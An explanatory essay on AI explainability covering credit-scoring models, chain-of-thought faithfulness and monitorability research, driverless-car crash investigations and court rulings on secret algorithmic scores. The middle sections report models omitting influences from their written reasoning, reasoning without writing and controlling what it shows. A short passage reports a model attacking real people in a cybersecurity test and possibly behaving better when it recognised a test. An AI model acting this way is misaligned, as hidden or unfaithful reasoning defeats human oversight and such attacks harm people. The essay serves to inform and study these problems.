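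Suppose decisions are judged by the lender's own standards, and the lender wants to refuse anyone whose chance of repaying, given the facts it uses, is below 80 per cent. An applicant asks for £10,000, and the model correctly estimates her chance at 70 per cent. For a loan of £12,000, it would estimate 85 per cent when the true figure is 65. By its own rule, the lender was right to refuse the smaller loan, even though the model's error would have led it to approve the larger one.

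Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (which looks for input values that almost always settle the decision for similar people). If an explanation from any of these methods conflicts with common sense, and common sense is right, the model must be wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. Since most models are wrong somewhere, such a conflict is only a reason to look further.

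Other evidence can count directly against the decision. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the lender can correct the record and run the model again. The applicant may also have information that the model does not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts in response.

The lender could also train 100 models that are equally well supported by the data. If 70 of them refuse the applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The disagreement would not prove that she deserved the loan, but it would be a good reason for a loan officer to look at her case, and nobody would need to understand how any of the models works to notice it.

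### How Claude describes its own arithmetic

A chatbot's explanation of its own answer can be false for a different reason. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe how the model reached the answer. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 without carrying the one, but its explanation described carrying it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku actually used. On one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On a parallel route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two routes give 95. The researchers also checked the graph for the exact question that had prompted Claude's false account and found the same parallel routes, so Claude had not switched to the schoolbook method.

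Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by different processes. It learned to explain by imitating the human-written explanations in its training data. Training also adjusted its parameters in whatever way produced correct sums, and nothing required the resulting method to match the one it learned to describe.

A model's explanation can also be right. The same researchers described to Claude a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found active features for pre-eclampsia in the model, although the word did not appear in the question. When they suppressed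 these features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders. The condition that Claude named had therefore influenced its answer.

Both of Claude's explanations sound sensible, and nobody could tell from reading them which was true.

### Hints that models do not mention

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. The model can use what it has written, so the text may be part of the process that produces the answer. Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is present, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

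*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7 per cent. The table gives the rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
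| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

For these figures, another AI model, Sonnet, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A different automated check gave a higher average, 82.6 per cent. It also reversed the order of the two OLMo models, with the smaller at 80.2 per cent and the larger at 71.9. Moderate differences between models may therefore depend on which check is used. Seed-1.6-Flash scored even lower on the second check, so its low rate is not just a result of how the first check works.

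The test also demands less of a model than a real investigation would. The researchers knew what had influenced the answer because they had planted the hint. A model only had to mention that hint to pass, even if it left out everything else that mattered.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model could not have found the answer without it. A person almost certainly needs paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but probably knows the answer to 7 × 8 before writing out any working.

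AI models need to write out their reasoning less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. As 凤凰网 reported in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models the institute had tested before could solve only problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

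The institute also found that recent models can better control what their written reasoning contains when instructed to, though they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on this work, concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported declines in their latest models.

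OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to how developers build models. Models that predict text better after the first stage of training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Later training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but it expects monitoring through chains of thought to become harder as models become more intelligent. The changes that make models more capable may therefore make their written reasoning a less reliable guide to their decisions.

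Deciding a loan application is probably much easier for a leading model than solving a 40-minute maths problem. The model may not need to write anything to decide, so its written reasons might have little to do with the result. Chains of thought should be more informative on long tasks that a model cannot complete without writing out its reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful for behaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide.

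### What an imperfect account can catch

An explanation that is sometimes false can still be worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that monitoring chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour. It still recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, because it can reveal a model's intention to misbehave. One co-author, Yoshua Bengio, told Canadian MPs that it was probably unreasonable to demand a detailed explanation of every decision.

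Suppose a lender's chatbot makes 1,000 recommendations, and a remark about the applicant's religion improperly influences 100 of them. If the model mentions the remark in about 70 per cent of those cases, a reviewer who reads every chain of thought will find about 70 and miss about 30. Of the roughly 930 recommendations in which the reviewer finds no problem, the remark will have influenced about 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the original 1,000. If the model mentions the remark in only 40 per cent of the influenced cases, as with Seed-1.6-Flash, that share rises to about 6 per cent.

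In this example, a chain of thought that gives religion as a reason is strong evidence of a problem, but one that does not mention religion is only weak evidence that there is none. The real rates could also be worse than those for hints, because developers may have trained a model not to give religion as a reason.

### Explanations that anyone can check

Counterfactual explanations are easier to verify. Suppose the lender tells the first applicant, whom its eleven-parameter network refused, "With £5,000 more income you would have been accepted." Anyone with access to the network can check this by changing her income from £30,000 to £35,000 and running it again. Node A comes to 1.6 and node B to 0.55, so the result is 1.6 − 0.825 − 0.3 = 0.475. This is above zero, so the network would accept her and the statement is true.

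A counterfactual also does not depend on a comparison person. Under the two-input score, the refused applicant would have reached 15 points with no missed payments, or with an income of £50,000, whether the lender compared her with Ruth or Omar. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites the criticism that people need statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret most explanations of this kind correctly. It notes that counterfactuals seem to avoid some of the usual objections to algorithmic explanations.

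However, a counterfactual describes the model and does not predict what will happen if the applicant acts on it. Under the lender's original points score, the first applicant needed an income of £40,000 to reach the pass mark of eight. If she gets that income by moving to a new employer, her three years in the job fall to zero. She then scores five, and the lender refuses her again.

The lender can also choose which counterfactual to give. A model that penalises people from certain postcodes might still approve them at a higher income. The lender could then truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

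Applicants could get round this by testing the system themselves. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right for people to submit changed inputs, see whether the outcome changes and use the results in an appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a limited set of relevant inputs. An applicant who suspected that her postcode had counted against her could change it and check whether the decision changed, and the lender would not have to reveal the model's parameters.

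## Whether unexplained systems put the public at greater risk

A refused borrower may be able to change an input, run the lender's system again and appeal, but a pedestrian has no such options with a driverless car. Pedestrians depend on the developer to find dangerous faults before the car is on public roads, and on investigators to find any that remain before they hurt somebody else. Both jobs are harder if nobody can explain the system's decisions. Driverless cars provide good evidence of how much this matters because US agencies publish investigations of their failures.

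### How a missing explanation could hurt someone

A developer who cannot explain a system may release it with a dangerous flaw. The pneumonia project avoided this partly by luck, because one of its models was readable.

After an accident, engineers who cannot find the cause have to repair the system by trial and error. Suppose a self-driving car drives into roadworks, and its developer retrains it on thousands of pictures of traffic cones. The car then handles every recorded scene correctly. But if it crashed because low sun hid the cones, and few of the new pictures show low sun, the fault is still there. An engineer who knew the cause would have known to test the car in low sun.

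A fault in an AI system is more dangerous when the software is copied, since thousands of cars may then have the same fault. Staff may also rely on outputs they cannot check. For example, a nurse may see a low risk score with no reasons attached and send the patient home.

Using the same system in many places and trusting it too much can do harm even when everyone understands how it works. If a lender enters the wrong penalty in its points-based credit score, every branch will repeat the mistake. When a system's decisions are unexplained, people take longer to notice such mistakes, which adds to the harm. The clearest evidence against unexplained systems would be an accident caused by a flaw that careful developers could not have seen, or a repair that failed because nobody knew what had gone wrong.

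### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's records from Uber. The table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

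| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
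| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded that history each time it changed the object's classification. As a woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the next lane.

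At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away and traveling at 45 miles an hour. It needed roughly 140 feet to stop within the braking limits Uber had set, so a correct prediction at that point would have left about 100 feet to spare.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had programmed the delay so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown and hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

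The operator had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its operators badly. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

The safety driver relied too much on the system, but she could have checked its output by looking through the windscreen, without having it explained. The other failures were design choices that people at Uber could have found by reading their own specifications. For example, according to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

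The table does not explain why the software classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Uber could make useful repairs without knowing why. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable. The first change reduces the harm from a wrong classification, whatever its cause.

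### The car that drove on

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed why the car had not stayed still. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors: the software failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own location.

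*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses Exponent's report to reconstruct how this happened. The software last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. After that, it mostly registered that something occupied the space ahead, which was enough to make it brake. She was then so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software concluded that something had struck the side of the car and began to pull over, as its designers intended after a minor collision. An error in its map also contributed to the decision to move.

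A side camera showed the woman's lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body and the software treated the slipping as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman also found that, before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. If the Cruise car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would have avoided her completely. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The system worked as built, but its builders had not prepared it for this situation.

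Cruise's managers then made matters worse. Remote staff in Arizona were connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the crash, but the crisis team in San Francisco did not work out until early the next morning that the car had dragged someone. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those briefings, but its staff did not point out the dragging. At three of them, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later.

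Regulators therefore lacked facts that Cruise already had. Better tools for reading neural networks would not have helped them.

### If one network did everything

Engineers had divided driving into stages, such as detecting an object, classifying it, predicting its path and planning the car's response. Investigators could explain both crashes because the software had recorded a readable result from each stage.

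Other systems use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, an approach called end-to-end driving. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, does not rely on this approach alone, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that it is hard to understand how such systems reach their decisions. The company has an interest in criticising a design it rejected, but the Tempe crash suggests that its warning is reasonable.

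If a single network had been driving in Tempe, its log could have contained the images, the network's activations and the commands to steer or brake, but no entry reading "bicycle, standing still". Investigators could still have removed the bicycle from the images, or added a crosswalk under the woman's feet, and run the network again. If it had braked with the bicycle removed, they would have known that the bicycle had affected the decision, much as Karvonen and colleagues found that misleading names had affected a language model's answers.

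But if the network had lost track of the woman's movement from one image to the next, investigators would discover this only if they thought to test for it. Repair would also be harder. Uber could fix the particular stage of its software that had been discarding an object's history, but the developer of a single network would probably have to retrain it and then test whether the behaviour had gone.

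Each Waymo car has a separate safety system that checks every path the main software generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This can prevent a crash even if no one knows why the main software generated a dangerous path. However, the safety system also uses AI. Waymo has also replaced many small modules, such as one just for detecting pedestrians, with fewer, larger models because so many modules were too hard to maintain. That probably leaves fewer points where one part passes a readable result to another.

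### A good average and a closed lane

Waymo's overall safety record is the best evidence that the public can benefit from a system whose decisions nobody fully explains. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

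Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. Together, the two figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

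Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, so past miles may not describe the cars now on the road. An average can also hide a particular danger. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

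Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's recall documents record eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. That is reassuring, but 11 incidents is a small sample. Even if each incident had carried a one-in-four chance of a collision, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of no collisions in all 11. Regulators could therefore accept that Waymo's average safety record is excellent and still have good reason to protect people who work in closed lanes.

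### Two faults joined by "and/or"

This was Waymo's second software recall in 2026 for such incidents. In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The first fault, which could make a car enter a zone it had recognised to avoid a lorry, requires changing the car's priorities, while the second requires improving its perception. Waymo changed both, and by 29 June it had updated every car capable of driving without a human.

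Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones. The first repair may have dealt with only some of the causes, or new conditions may have exposed a different fault. Waymo's public account of the November recall does not establish which explanation is right. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) gives no cause, reporting only that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix for its fleet of 4,488 cars.

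Waymo gave a clearer explanation for a second recall, filed the same day. One of its cars was in a collision after it followed an officer's directions at an intersection and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Of these cases, the closed-lane recall is the most likely example of a repair that failed because nobody could explain the fault. But Waymo's engineers may know much more about the cause than the company has published. If so, the problem for the public is secrecy rather than an opaque system. The engineers may also have understood the fault in June but not tested the repair enough.

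It would take a long time to confirm a new repair on the road without knowing the cause. The 11 incidents happened over 40 days, or 0.275 a day. Suppose Waymo's cars return to the freeways and drive as much as before, and California wants to be 95 per cent confident that a new repair has cut the rate by at least nine-tenths, to 0.0275 a day. The cars would have to drive for

3 / 0.0275 ≈ 109 days

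without a single incident. This is the same rule as for trials without a failure, with days in place of trials. The real wait would be longer, because the incidents are not independent. When one car misreads a closure, others that follow it may do the same.

If Waymo knew the cause, it could recreate the particular circumstances thousands of times in simulation and would need road driving only to confirm the result. But California has not demanded that Waymo explain the mechanism. According to Sataua, the state's restrictions will stay until Waymo shows its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

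### A clear cause, and more school buses

Waymo had a much more precise explanation for an earlier fault, but the problem continued after the repair. In autumn 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved it.

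Engineers traced the fault to the software's intermediate judgements in October, within weeks of the first known incident. By 17 November they had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars, so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over moving out of its way. Waymo knew of no collisions resulting from the fault.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

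At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus picking up children. It sent a remote worker a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These details come from a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

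In this case, the car acted on a wrong answer from a person. The NTSB's account does not explain why the software needed a person's input on a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. So Waymo's explanation of the 2025 incidents, even if correct, did not cover every way a car could end up passing a school bus.

### When an AI agent does the damage

General-purpose AI leaves investigators with less evidence. A language model has no list of classifications like the one from Tempe. It may write out its reasoning, but that text can omit factors that influenced its output.

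Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated could explain some of the attacks, but not those where the model, if asked, said that real people would be harmed. The results therefore do not point to a single fault that a developer could repair.

It is also unclear whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. This is a clearer example of a repair that nobody can verify than any of the driving cases.

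### How much harm came from missing explanations

In the two driving cases where investigators have established how someone was killed or severely injured, opacity played a small part at most. Uber's car killed a woman because its designers had not allowed for a pedestrian in her situation, had built in a delay before braking and had relied on an operator who was not watching. Cruise's car dragged a woman because its software lost track of her and its designers let it move after a collision without waiting for a person to check. A full explanation of how each car's network classified the woman might have helped engineers improve its perception, but each company could have prevented much of the harm with more cautious rules about braking and moving.

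Missing explanations may have contributed to Waymo's failed repair on freeways, though none of the closed-lane incidents hurt anyone. Other Waymo cases are unresolved. Claims Journal reports that the NTSB and NHTSA are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.

These cases probably understate the danger of opaque systems. Investigators could explain the Uber and Cruise crashes because those cars recorded readable intermediate steps, so the crashes don't show what happens when a system records none. A flaw that nobody can identify is also less likely to appear in an accident report, because investigators may instead blame a cause they can find, such as the operator or the road. So the finding that opacity did little harm in these crashes should not reassure anyone about a car driven by a single network or about an AI agent.

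### Data that would separate the causes

To find out how much harm missing explanations cause, regulators would need the same information about every serious incident and near miss: what the developer had tested, what warnings its staff had given or its logs contained, what cause it found, and whether the same behaviour returned after the repair.

An incident would be evidence that opacity increases risk only if the developer had tested competently and still could not have found the flaw, or could not identify the cause afterwards. If test logs had already shown the fault and nobody acted, management failed. If an ordinary test would have revealed the fault and nobody ran one, the testing was poor.

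Regulators could then compare how often faults return after repair. If, for example, faults returned after 10 of 100 repairs where the cause was confirmed and 40 of 100 where it was not, that would suggest that missing explanations lead to failed repairs. But the faults that are hardest to explain may also be the hardest to repair, so regulators would have to compare faults of similar difficulty. They could also compare single-network cars with cars that record intermediate steps, on the same roads and over enough miles to measure rare failures.

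NHTSA's school-bus inquiry may provide a little of this evidence, because the agency intends to find out what caused the incidents that happened after Waymo's repair. If most of them had the cause that Waymo identified in 2025, the company understood the fault but did not fix it properly; otherwise, its explanation was too narrow.

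## What people are owed when an automated decision goes against them

Safety regulators can demand a carmaker's records, but someone who loses a job, a loan or their liberty partly because of a computer's score often has little more than the score. Courts have disagreed about what else that person should get.

### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial program that Rudin compared with three simple rules. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk, including violent crime, from one to ten. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation,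 citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, but not how much each answer counted. He argued that this secrecy violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information.

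In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. It must also say that the program was not meant for sentencing, which its developer has confirmed, according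 to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Loomis's sentence stood, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Being able to check the answers is of limited use when the scoring is secret. If the list had shown 12 arrests when there had been only ten, Loomis could have pointed out the mistake, but he could not have known whether correcting it would lower his scores. The secrecy also left open whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, as Loomis believed, or only compared men with other men, as the state said. The court approved the program's use of gender without finding out.

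Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it over her objection.

The ruling relies heavily on the finding that the scores did not affect the sentence. That leaves defendants poorly protected when a score does affect it, because a judge who reads that the method is secret still cannot tell how much to trust the score.

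### Teachers who could not check their scores

From 2011, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. The score compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the Texas average. SAS divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that difference, and put teachers with a result below −2 in the lowest of five categories.

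Suppose a teacher's pupils progressed three points less than average. Dividing that shortfall by a standard error of 1.6 gives a score of −1.88, in the second-lowest category. If the standard error were 1.4, the score would be −2.14, in the lowest. A small mistake in the data or the program could therefore put a teacher's job at risk, since the district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

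SAS kept its program secret from the district as well as the teachers, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It said a correction would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

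The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned their dismissals because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. The Houston court held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores independently, but it did not order SAS to reveal its program. It said that a public body should give up a policy of using a secret algorithm for such important decisions if it cannot do so fairly, and that the company could then keep its program secret.

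The ruling let the claim go to trial without deciding it. The court dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for firing them. It rejected that argument because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". So the teachers had a good case for being allowed to check whether SAS had followed its method correctly, but not for making the district use a better one.

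The case was settled before it reached a verdict, as Education Week (2017) reported that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

The two courts reached different results partly because the scores played different roles. The Wisconsin judge gave reasons besides the score for Loomis's sentence, whereas Houston's policy made a low score grounds for losing a job. Loomis could also check at least some of the information about him, while a teacher would have needed the test results of pupils across the state to check a score.

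### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the firm had assessed her, it replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

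Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to say more because its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough. The firm still gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again. The court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the formula and the value the firm had assigned to each fact about her. He also recommended giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the firm had used the same calculation throughout.

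The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used CK's personal data to reach its result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let CK tell which of her data the firm used. The firm cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is complicated.

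The court held that sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is mainly meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Alan Fern's trace of every node in a neural network would therefore fail the court's test.

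The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in 2017. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment of her differed from the score it sent her, the company would also have to explain the difference.

A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person can see. An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret, but the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. It left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive.

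### When disclosure is not enough

The Houston teachers' problem was secrecy, which disclosure can fix. With the program and all the data, an expert could have rerun the calculation and found any mistakes. But rerunning it would not necessarily have explained a low score. If SAS had used a billion-parameter neural network, a teacher with a complete copy could have confirmed her score without learning why it was low. The applicant refused by the lender's eleven-parameter network is in a similar position.

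It is unclear whether COMPAS was opaque as well as secret. If it mostly added up points, publishing the points would have explained most of Loomis's result. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. This supports Rudin's view that courts could use a readable score instead, which would remove any opacity and, if they published it, the secrecy too.

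The Houston court wanted teachers to be able to check their scores, but did not require anyone to explain the scores in terms a teacher could follow. Under the EU judgment, CK has a right to an understandable explanation, though not necessarily to everything she would need to check it herself. Someone facing a system that is both secret and opaque needs both protections.

How hard it is to comply with the EU judgment depends on how courts interpret it. The lender could easily tell its refused applicant that an income of £32,000 would have been enough, even if its network were much larger. If that satisfies the law, companies can comply without understanding how their models work. But courts may take the "principles" a network applies to mean its hidden policies, like the one in the lender's node B that penalised years in the job. Nobody can reliably describe such policies in a very large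 network, so under this stricter reading companies would have to use simpler models for decisions like the one about CK.

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that people affected by an AI system need justifications as well as descriptions of how it works. Under the lender's points score, for example, an applicant can see that she loses three points for a missed payment. To argue that this is too harsh, she would want to know why the lender chose three, and how much more often people with a missed payment fail to repay.

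### Rights to an explanation in Europe

CK's case was about Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can put their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

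The word "solely" excludes many decisions. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) points out that this right to an explanation would apply only to "robot judges", not to judges who use AI for advice. The right would not have helped Loomis, because a human judge sentenced him.

Lenders cannot escape the rule just by buying scores from another company. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2023 EU court ruling that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if it plays a determining role in whether the lender grants credit. A newer EU directive on consumer credit, whose provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, goes further by covering any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation and a review of the decision.

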